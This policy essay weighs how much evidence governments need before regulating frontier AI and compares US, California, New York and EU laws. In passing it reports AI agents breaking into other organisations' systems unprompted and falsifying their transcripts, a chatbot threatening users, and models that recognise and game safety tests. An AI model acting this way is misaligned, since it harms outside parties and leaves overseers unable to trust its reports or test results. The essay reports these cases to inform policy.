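Five days before the veto, seventeen researchers published a careful version of the case in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They accepted that AI is risky and thought much more dangerous models were likely to appear soon. They still wanted the evidence to meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopted "highly committal policy", because a law that misunderstands the risk may do more harm than good.

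*A Path* does not say how high the standard should be or which policies are highly committal. It does propose a blueprint that would match possible events, such as a model gaining a particular ability, to policy responses, but it leaves the contents to later meetings. With such a blueprint, people who disagree about how likely an event is could still agree on what to do if it happens. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) similarly suggests setting the required evidence for individual assessments before testing, where feasible, and justifying it by how severe and reversible an error would be. Either method would make it harder for a company to dismiss each new study as insufficient.

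The 17 researchers also wanted studies of marginal risk, the risk that AI adds beyond existing technologies such as search engines. The laboratory trial with novices studied marginal risk by comparing people who had AI with people who had only the internet.

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), takes a stricter position. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024), he argues that governments should go beyond existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risks. He wrote that discussion of those risks had so far rested on "research questions and hypotheticals". He cites a group of leading experts in support, but defines marginal risk more narrowly than *A Path* does, as a new class of risk that forces a fundamental change in policy. If AI doubled the number of ordinary break-ins, the 17 researchers would count that as a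 large marginal risk, but Casado might not count it at all.

a16z has since promoted his view that governments should regulate how people use AI and leave its development alone. The firm argues that uncertainty about regulation already discourages companies from releasing open models and favours large companies over startups. Casado is frank about his interest in the matter. He told Fortune (2024) that as a venture capitalist he clearly had a bias, and that he should not be driving the conversation.

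The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research organisation that applies economics to law, calls its approach "strategic forbearance". In comments to the White House science office, it recommends that agencies apply existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety to AI while they gather evidence. Nobody yet knows most of the ways people will use AI, so an early rule could forbid good uses and miss the real harms. Waiting leaves time to write a better rule, though that rule won't help if the harm has become unavoidable by then.

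ICLE's main precedent is commercial spaceflight. In 2004 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration from regulating the safety of people aboard private spacecraft until it had more experience, unless a serious incident occurred. Operators had to warn passengers of the risks in writing and get their consent. Companies later developed reusable rockets, and ICLE credits the policy with helping the industry grow.

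The precedent is a weaker argument for waiting than it looks. Congress meant the ban to end in 2012 but has repeatedly extended it, now until 2028. The ban also covers only the safety of people who choose to fly. The FAA kept its power to protect everyone on the ground, and Hugging Face was in a similar position to them, since it had not chosen to take the risk when OpenAI's agents broke in. Under the 2004 law, a serious incident is also a reason to start regulating.

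Forbearance also depends on agencies learning from what companies do. Yet ICLE wants Congress to override state laws on how developers design, train and validate models, and it criticizes a California law that only requires developers to publish information about their training data. Without such laws, agencies would learn mostly from failures visible from outside, and they can miss those too. For example, the agency that runs Medicare in Australia learned of the break-in to its own portal only when OpenAI emailed it.

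### Whether forecasts of catastrophe count

Arvind Narayanan, one of the 17 researchers, and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They make this argument in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

A forecaster can derive a probability from similar past events, as car insurers do, but AI has never caused an extinction. A forecaster can also use a well-tested theory. Astronomers, for example, use physics and observations of thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often a catastrophic one will occur. No comparable theory exists for AI, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI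 by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median among forecasters with strong track records was 0.38 percent.

Narayanan and Kapoor also show that track records can't establish who is right about rare events. Suppose one forecaster always reports the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1 percent. The second will exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. But if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, the two differ on only about one event in 100, and by at most one percentage point. Their average scores therefore differ by roughly 0.0001, while luck typically moves the score on a single forecast by about 0.3. Telling the two apart would take around 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another.

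This is a strong argument against treating 3 percent as a measurement, but a weaker one against acting. Even a thousandth of the track-record forecasters' median would exceed the 1 in 400,000 probability at which the earlier $100 billion control broke even.

The choice of forecast starts to matter when a policy is expensive and may not work. Suppose a pause in AI development cost $10 trillion and removed only 1 percent of the extinction risk. With extinction again valued at $80 quadrillion, the pause would break even if the extinction risk were 1.25 percent. That is below the AI experts' median forecast but above the other forecasters' median. A government would then have to decide whose guess to believe, and also guess how much a pause would help.

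Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of evidence on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. They favour policies that would help even if the risk of extinction were negligible. But they also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase that risk, and promise to defend this in a later essay. One reader commented on the essay that uncertainty applies to both sides. That is fair, because their claim is also a forecast about an event with no precedent.

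### How a demand for proof can delay it

Casper and colleagues argue that the existing evidence on AI is a skewed sample of its effects. Researchers can easily test whether a language model makes hateful statements about a group. A model that passes may still show subtler bias in the ideas it associates with that group, which is harder to test for, and its effects on society once millions of people use it are harder still to measure. In addition, many benchmarks meant to measure safety turned out to mostly reflect a model's general capability.

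A record of safe operation can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before breaking apart on its tenth in 1986. Its earlier successes had made engineers less likely to heed safety warnings.

Companies decide what outsiders learn. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes threatened its users. The company patched the problem but never published a report on the technical and management decisions behind it. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) also mentions reports that Meta may have submitted a specially tuned model to a public ranking and released a different one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them.

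Much of the research also comes from the industry or depends on it. Hiscott cites a study of a few prestigious universities in which 88 percent of AI faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or received money from them. Casper and colleagues point out that *A Path* left out commercial ties held by five of its 17 authors. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded companies that AI rules might affect. A note added in October 2024 acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations but did not say what they were.

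These ties are a good reason to check a claim, but they don't refute it. They also don't all bias people in the same direction. Hiscott notes that some leaders of AI companies stress the dangers, perhaps so that regulators will turn to them for guidance. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasts exaggerate the risk, because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to study it. Measurements quite possibly understate the harm from AI while forecasts overstate it.

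*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) studies the evidence people submit to US federal agencies in public comments. It distinguishes issue advocates, who use evidence to narrow the options towards a preferred policy, from honest brokers, who use it to widen the range of options. By these definitions, nearly everyone in this dispute is sometimes an issue advocate, including Casper and his co-authors.

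Their best argument is that some rules, such as a duty to test models or report incidents, produce evidence, and this holds whatever anyone's motives are. If lawmakers refuse to pass those rules until someone demonstrates a risk, they cut off a main source of the evidence they are waiting for. Under the 1976 chemicals law, EPA often needed evidence of risk before it could order a test. Courts can create the same problem. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) finds that claims about AI often fail before trial because plaintiffs need evidence to obtain a company's records and need those records to get the evidence.

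Casper and colleagues are less convincing when they set Lofgren's letter beside statements by opponents of tobacco and climate regulation and ask readers to guess which is which. The wording is similar, but someone who honestly believed the evidence was thin would use much the same words as someone who was stalling.

### Fifteen ways to gather evidence

To escape the trap, Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a required nutrition label is process. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules now. They propose 15 goals:

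- Governments would set up institutes to study AI risks and evaluate systems.
- Developers would register their frontier systems and document nine things in all, counting registration: intended behaviour and basic facts such as scale, internal risk assessments, independent assessments, plans to reduce risks, monitoring after release, security, use of computing power, and procedures for shutting a system down.
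- Authorities would receive these documents in full and the public would get redacted copies. Courts could compare a defendant's documents with those of its competitors.
- Further rules would require labels on AI-generated content, protect whistleblowers and make developers report serious incidents promptly.

By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 in February 2025, while the United States, Britain and Canada had each adopted only the first. No country they examined let courts compare documents in this way.

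A rule for gathering evidence can be worthwhile even when the risk is too small or too uncertain to justify a control. Suppose the earlier product, which might cause $10 billion in harm, has a 1 percent chance of doing so. A $100 million control that would prevent half the harm isn't worth imposing. But a report that showed whether the product was harmful, in time for the regulator to act, would be worth 1 percent of the control's $4.9 billion net benefit, or $49 million. Even with only a one-in-five chance of showing this, the report would be worth $9.8 million. A $5 million reporting rule would therefore be justified before anyone had demonstrated a risk.

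A report has that value to the regulator only if it could change what the regulator does about the product. Process rules therefore can't stay wholly separate from substantive ones, and critics who see them as a slippery slope are partly right. Casper and colleagues reply that any later restriction would come from officials persuaded by the evidence, and that a democracy shouldn't be protected from information about the products it uses.

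Process rules are not always cheap. A requirement to complete clinical trials, for example, governs how a company develops a drug, but it can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and keep the drug off the market for years. Most of the 15 goals would be a light burden because developers would only have to produce documents, and could still release a model however worrying the documents were.

Their costs also vary widely. Registering a model means filling out a form. Independent assessments require skilled people and access to confidential systems, and thorough incident reporting requires searching through huge numbers of records. OpenAI's review of its own records, at more than $500,000 a day, would cost over $180 million if it lasted a year, which a large developer can afford but a small one could not.

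One way to spare small developers is to apply the rules only above a certain amount of computing power. *A Path* objected that no solid evidence supported the thresholds then in use. Casper and colleagues accept that computing power is a poor measure of danger, but they argue that a badly placed threshold does little harm when the only consequence is extra paperwork. That argument is persuasive for registration but much less so for independent assessments. Letting courts compare documents also goes beyond paperwork, because it could change who wins a lawsuit. According to *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), EU law's principle of proportionality already rules out measures whose burden clearly outweighs their benefit, even when they are suitable and necessary.

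The objection in *A Path* therefore doesn't apply to most of the low-cost goals, because it concerned only highly committal policy. *A Path* recommended more transparency, reporting of harmful incidents and tests before release, and said that a registry of capable models might help. Casper and colleagues complain that it gave regulators no particular role in most of these measures. The two groups mainly disagree about whether governments should make them compulsory now. Casado and ICLE differ more from both groups, since they would leave AI development largely to existing law.

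None of the 15 goals requires a developer to prove that its model is safe, which some scholars also want. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) describes several proposals that would shift the burden of proof to developers, on the grounds that they know more about their models than regulators do. It also proves that such schemes can work fully only when the regulator's standard has a particular mathematical form.

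### Evidence beyond observed harm

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of scholars for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues argued that governments should consider simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with earlier technologies as well as observed harm. They wrote that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm.

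The nuclear example is a much stronger argument for acting on the results of a simulated cyberattack, which tests an ability directly, than for acting on a story about superintelligence. Physicists could predict the first explosion in 1945 because they had a theory tested by measurements of how uranium and plutonium atoms split and by controlled chain reactions. As Narayanan and Kapoor argue, predictions that AI will escape human control have no such theory behind them.

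The historical comparisons are useful for understanding how companies and regulators behave when a product may be dangerous, but they provide little evidence of how dangerous AI is. Bommasani and colleagues draw on tobacco and fossil fuels to argue for independent checks on companies' claims, though they stress that AI companies may not have the same motives. They also cite pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts as cases in which regulation supported both innovation and public trust.

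They also noted that the evidence had changed quickly since the veto. Within eight months, Anthropic had added stronger safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model needed them, and OpenAI had warned that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Lofgren's remark about the lack of evidence fairly described the published research in 2024, but a law that took a year to pass would have applied to different models.

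In July 2025 Bommasani and 19 other scholars, several of whom had also written *A Path*, published an article in *Science* on how policy could speed up research. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), he said the aim was "to avoid being paralyzed by the lack of high-quality evidence". The group wanted governments to encourage outside testing before release, with the testers' time and level of access made public, and to legally protect researchers who test models in good faith. Bommasani also acknowledged that people had used demands for evidence to obstruct regulation.

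The *International AI Safety Report*, which a group of governments commissioned in 2023, calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". The first edition warned that early measures might be ineffective or unnecessary. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues put more weight on the danger that ineffective measures become entrenched, but still warn that waiting for conclusive data could leave society vulnerable. The danger of entrenchment is a good argument for expiry dates and scheduled reviews, like those that Article 5.7 of the WTO agreement requires of provisional measures. It is a weaker argument for doing nothing, because the absence of a rule can also become entrenched once companies build their businesses around it.

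The report recommends no policies. Its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, told Transformer that this "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". Casper, Bommasani and Kapoor all belonged to its writing group, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. They could evidently agree on a summary of the evidence while disagreeing about how much of it a government needs before regulating.

### Whether states already have a duty to act

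Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that the precautionary principle and the human right to life together legally require states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction, even though nobody agrees on the probability. They regard the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law, so scientific uncertainty does not excuse delay when the harm could be irreversible. They add that the right to life obliges states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them.

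The legal status of the precautionary principle is disputed, and in its *Hormones* ruling the WTO's Appellate Body declined to decide whether it had become general international law. Claims based on the right to life may also require evidence of the risk, because the European Court of Human Rights has often asked whether officials knew, or should have known, of a real and immediate risk to someone's life. The court has also required states to regulate dangerous industrial activities, and those rulings are a more promising precedent for AI.

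Druzin and colleagues rely heavily on general agreement that the risk of extinction is "non-zero". That can't be enough, since almost anything carries a non-zero risk of extinction. They also report that over a third of AI researchers think AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war, and that these respondents put the odds of extinction at 10 percent or more. In the survey behind the "over a third" figure, respondents were asked only whether such a catastrophe was plausible. The 10 percent figure appears to come from a different survey.

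Even if the duty exists, it leaves open which control a government should choose. A government could plausibly claim to have met the duty by registering frontier models and requiring independent tests, which is roughly what Casper and colleagues want anyway.

### How far the comparison with biotechnology holds

The arguments for a high threshold closely resemble Marden's three tenets. Casado wants to regulate the uses of AI and not its development, much as American officials looked at the modified product and not the method that made it. His objection to hypotheticals matches the demand for verifiable risks. ICLE thinks existing statutes can handle most of the problem, which was also the position of the 1986 framework.

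The two technologies do have a lot in common. Genetic engineering can produce insulin or weedkiller-resistant corn, and one AI model can help write a sales letter or a hacking tool. A rule aimed at the general technique would treat very different risks alike. Some early fears have also faded in both fields. Casado recalls that many people thought OpenAI's GPT-2, a language model from 2019, was too dangerous to release. By 2024 the public had been using far more powerful models for years, and he considered the effects on security minimal. He also saw no meaningful example of fake AI videos or audio skewing that year's presidential election.

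However, biologists lost their fear of recombinant DNA after a long run of experiments with much the same organisms. AI models change too fast to build up a similar record, so GPT-2's harmlessness is evidence only about GPT-2 and models like it. Sixteen months after Casado's article appeared, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview had completed the institute's simulated network attack.

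The scientific argument for ignoring the process, which relied partly on the precision of the new genetic methods, is also weaker for AI. AI developers know less about their products than ordinary programmers do, because they train a model on data instead of writing its behaviour line by line. Hiscott compares the result to the weather or the economy. Investigators have to look at the training process to find out whether it encouraged the July agents' behaviour.

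Nor would regulating only the uses of AI have covered the break-in, which happened during an internal test.

The small number of frontier developers makes regulation easier. EPA had about 62,000 existing chemicals to consider, too many to review individually, while a regulator could realistically examine every frontier model. But those developers also hold most of the evidence.

One similarity with biotechnology favours more caution. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall all the copies. Ecologists had the same worry about engineered microbes that multiply after release. Openly released models have large benefits, and Narayanan and Kapoor ask how a government could justify taking those away because of a speculative risk. But a regulator that waits for demonstrated harm before restricting such a model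 will be too late to withdraw it.

### Who has moved since the incidents of 2026

The clearest shifts came before the incidents. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and a year later signed a narrower law that relies mainly on disclosure. Bommasani and several of his co-authors went from asking for a high standard of evidence to explaining how governments could help produce evidence. This was partly a change of emphasis, since *A Path* had already called for more transparency.

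OpenAI, the company at the centre of the incidents, has since given outside evaluators more access. It may have changed its mind, but legal and public pressure also gave it reasons to expand access.

Casado, ICLE, Narayanan and Kapoor, and Casper and his co-authors all made these arguments before the incidents. The incidents most weaken Casado's claim that the discussion rests on hypotheticals. Agents that break into another company's systems without being told to are a documented danger, and arguably a new class of risk even by his demanding definition. As for ICLE's argument, the events of July 2026 look much like the serious incident that would have let the FAA start regulating under the spaceflight law.

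Narayanan and Kapoor have less to revise because they objected to estimates of extinction risk, and a break-in at Hugging Face does little to make those estimates more reliable. They could consistently support strict rules for testing agents and still reject a pause based on a 3 percent chance of human extinction. Casper and his co-authors can point out that outsiders learned most of the details only because OpenAI chose to share them. Their opponents can answer that the evidence emerged largely without the rules Casper's group proposed, though in the Medicare case this took almost three months.

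## What AI laws require before they apply

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California and the European Union already had AI laws that covered OpenAI. Both laws apply once a developer has used a set amount of computing power to train a model, whether or not anyone has found that model dangerous. The US federal government has relied mostly on guidance and voluntary promises.

How much evidence an AI law requires depends on what triggers it, who must prove what, and what a developer may do while nobody knows how dangerous its model is.

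### Federal advice against precaution

The closest thing to Marden's rule in American AI policy is *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020), a memorandum that Russell Vought, the White House budget director, sent to federal agencies in November 2020. Vought favoured "evidence-based regulations that address specific and identifiable risks". He told agencies to avoid a precautionary approach "that holds AI systems to an impossibly high standard", but did not forbid all precaution.

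Under Vought's test, which was much like the White House test of 1992, an agency should weigh the expected costs of an AI application against its expected benefits, and compare the application with whatever it would replace. If self-driving cars crashed less often than human drivers, the rules should presumably allow them. Vought did not require proof of harm, since agencies could describe in words any effect they could not measure. But he warned that some risk always remains, including the risk of "not knowing what is currently unknown". An agency that knew too little could do nothing, or run a pilot programme to collect data.

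The memorandum has probably had little effect on frontier AI. Vought focused on "narrow" AI, meaning software for specific tasks, and he could only guide how agencies used powers they already had. No later administration appears to have formally withdrawn his instructions, but Stanford researchers reported in 2022 that 88 percent of the agencies they examined had not published the plans he asked for. Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* praised the sector-by-sector approach but cited "real causes for concern" about its long-term effect on regulation.

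In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the second Trump administration also told agencies to remove rules that hinder AI. But it accepted that the most powerful models might soon create new dangers from cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and it wanted a centre in the Commerce Department to test for them. The government could begin testing without evidence of harm, but it needed developers to cooperate, and a worrying result would not by itself have stopped a release.

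### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promised four layers of oversight: internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board.

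The accord, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length, promises that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Its controls apply without anyone first having to show that a model is dangerous. They cover training as well as the period after release, so they address incidents like the July break-in.

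However, the auditor assesses only whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", so a company could pass with weak controls that worked as designed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. They did accept that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law as the technology develops.

### What Congress is considering

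Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by 2 December 2026, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). The leading proposal, the FRONTIER Act, has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Jay Obernolte of California and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). They introduced the bill on 23 July, three days after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

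The bill would apply to any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, an operation being a single addition or multiplication. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes three tiers:

- Every such developer would publish reports on its models and report incidents.
- A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also register, publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit.
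- A developer with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also hire a licensed verification organisation. Roughly five companies are that large.

*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, gives a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day. None of the duties this penalty enforces depends on evidence that a model is dangerous.

The Secretary of Commerce would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk" before using the stronger power to suspend a model's development, release or internal use, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines that phrase as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this could cover a risk that is present today even if the harm is years away, so a court might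 have to decide how much "imminent" adds. The audits and incident reports would give the Secretary evidence for such a finding, much as EPA's power to order tests now helps it justify controls on chemicals.

Other bills set the threshold higher or lower. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain a way to shut their systems down, but the government could order a shutdown only when a system caused certain catastrophic incidents. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists, without requiring any finding about a particular model.

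### California's change of approach

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. It would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of mass casualties or comparable harm.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom wanted evidence about what AI systems could do and how fast they were improving, not proof that they had already caused harm. He appealed to "empirical evidence and science", but also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". His main complaint was that the bill sorted models by size. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, while a large model would face strict standards even when it did something basic.

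Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, rejected any implication that it lacked an empirical basis. In his statement, published by the California State Senate, he added that voluntary commitments are unenforceable and "rarely work out well for the public".

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same 10²⁶ trigger. The main difference is what a developer must do once it crosses the line. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains no ban on releasing a dangerous model. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model. One with annual revenue above $500 million must also:

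- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model;
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must do this in one of a few ways, such as helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. "Foreseeable" is a lower standard than "verifiable" because a good theoretical argument might meet it. The definition also includes a version of marginal risk, since it excludes risks from information that people can easily get from sources other than AI models.

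Developers set their own thresholds for dangerous abilities, but a large developer must follow the framework it publishes. If it promises to hold back any model with a particular ability, releasing such a model breaks the law. But it may well be free to release the model if it promised little or does not know whether the model has the ability.

The duty to report incidents has a high threshold. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Two of the four kinds of incident require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

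The Hugging Face break-in caused no known injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage. Only the fourth category has a clear chance of covering it, because agents falsified parts of their transcripts, but OpenAI could dispute whether that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law may therefore not have required a prompt report of one of the best-documented incidents so far, even though it is meant to produce early evidence.

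Two other California bills concern who checks developers' claims. As first proposed in 2025, SB 813 would have let private organisations approved by the state certify AI models, and AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with the state and meet standards of independence. Certification like SB 813's puts the burden of proof on a developer only if it seeks a certificate.

### Other states and the fight over preemption

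New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to SB 53. The amended law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 goes further on checking by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. How useful the audits are will depend partly on whether auditors can criticise a developer's safety plan or only confirm that the developer follows it.

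A similar bill failed in Utah. HB 286 had the same triggers as SB 53 and would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The White House told a state Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A demand for proof of harm does not explain this opposition well, since the bill mainly required developers to disclose information. The administration has said it wants one national standard.

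Federal attempts to override state AI laws have not produced a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on such laws. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Lennett's *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override burdensome state laws but opposed any new federal body to regulate AI broadly.

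The pressure may still have had an effect. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over that act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the replacement as based on notices, and quotes a privacy group's complaint that the new law removed important testing requirements.

If Congress preempted state reporting rules without replacing them, developers could withhold most of the evidence about how dangerous their models are. The FRONTIER Act would replace those rules. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that it would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal law. Trahan has since proposed letting stricter state laws survive, but Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by 1 December, according to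 Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

### Europe's presumption of risk

The EU's AI Act puts more of the burden on developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. A systemic risk is one that could spread widely and seriously affect matters such as public health or security, and its effects need only be "reasonably foreseeable".

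A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can then argue that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception, but it must substantiate the argument, and the model keeps its classification if the Commission is not persuaded. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but the Commission must then justify the decision with criteria such as the model's abilities and number of users.

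Providers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Providers do not need the Commission's approval before selling a model, so the law is much less strict than American drug law.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can order measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern".

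The Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn. Although this power is stronger, the provision sets no such evidence requirement for it, only that the step be necessary and appropriate. EU courts would probably impose an evidence requirement themselves. Under *Pfizer*, the Commission could not act on a purely hypothetical risk, and the restriction would have to be proportionate.

### Why legislators count operations

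A common estimate of training compute is:

operations = 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ training operations, above the European threshold and below the American one.

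A compute trigger resembles regulation by process, since it depends on how a developer made the model rather than what the model can do. Under Marden's first tenet, regulators should look only at the product. But compute is a better guide to a model's abilities than gene insertion is to a crop's dangers, because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable.

Compute is also easy to estimate before training starts, when there is no product to test. SB 53 requires California's technology department, when it reviews the law's definitions each year, to consider whether developers can know in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify it.

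Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that compute works best as a first filter for picking out models that deserve closer examination. Suppose developers release 1,000 models, ten of them dangerous, and a thorough evaluation costs $1 million per model, or $1 billion for all of them. If a compute trigger selects 30 models, including eight of the dangerous ones, evaluating all 30 costs $30 million, or $3.75 million for each dangerous model found. Evaluating the remaining 970 to find the other two would cost another $970 million, or $485 million for each dangerous model found.

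The same trigger would be a bad basis for a ban because it would stop 22 harmless models and miss two dangerous ones. If each missed model could cause billions of dollars in preventable harm, even the expensive search would be worth doing.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker objected in 2024 that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take an eighth as many in two years, or 1.25 × 10²⁵, which is well below the American threshold. Developers can also improve a model's results by letting it work longer on each problem, which adds nothing to its training compute.

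A regulator can lower the threshold as methods improve, but the law will then cover many more models. Europe's approach handles this better than California's, because the Commission can add a dangerous small model and a provider can argue for removing a harmless large one. California's revenue test creates a further gap, because a company with $400 million in revenue could train the same model as a larger rival without having to publish a safety framework.

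### When stronger controls begin

Most of these measures require disclosure, testing or audits even without proof of harm. Powers to stop a model generally require more evidence, or a presumption the developer has not rebutted.

| Law or policy | What triggers it | Who must show what | When nobody knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget-office memorandum (2020) | An agency considers regulating an AI application | The agency: that a rule is needed and its benefits justify its costs | No rule, or a pilot programme |
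| AI Action Plan (2025) | Possible national security risks | Government testers examine models with developers' cooperation | Release allowed |
| White House accord (2026) | A signatory trains and deploys frontier models | The company: that its own controls work | Release allowed |
| FRONTIER Act (bill, 2026) | 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for larger developers | The developer: its risk management; the Secretary of Commerce: imminent catastrophic risk, before an emergency order | Reporting duties apply, release allowed |
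| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | The developer: its precautions; the state: a violation, in court | Release allowed, with a risk of being sued |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | The developer: how it assesses and manages risk | Reporting duties apply, release generally allowed |
| California SB 813 (as first proposed) | A developer seeks certification | The developer: that it manages risk adequately | No certificate, but release allowed |
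| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Development of frontier models | The developer: its safety practices, with annual audits in Illinois from 2028 | Reporting duties apply, release generally allowed |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations, or a Commission decision | The provider: that a model above the line is an exception; the Commission: serious concern, before ordering risk reduction | The model counts as a systemic risk, but sale is allowed |

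This arrangement is close to what Casper and colleagues proposed, and it avoids the problem with the 1976 chemicals law, which required evidence before regulators could order tests. Its weak point in the United States is acting on the evidence once it exists. SB 53 gives no official the power to withdraw a model over an alarming report. California has had to ask a court for an injunction against OpenAI, and a court case can take longer than a model stays in use.

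### Whether trade rules could demand proof

The United States used trade law to challenge Europe's caution over genetically modified crops, but it could not easily do the same over AI. The WTO agreement that requires scientific evidence does not cover software. A separate agreement on technical standards for goods forbids rules that restrict trade more than necessary. It lists scientific information as one thing to consider when judging the risk, but does not require countries to base every rule on a risk assessment. A model that customers use over the internet is probably a service, which falls under different rules.

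Some newer trade agreements could affect how governments collect evidence. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, for instance, limits when governments can demand a company's source code as a condition of sale, though regulators may still require it for a specific investigation. Such a clause could limit routine inspections of AI models, but would not require regulators to prove harm.

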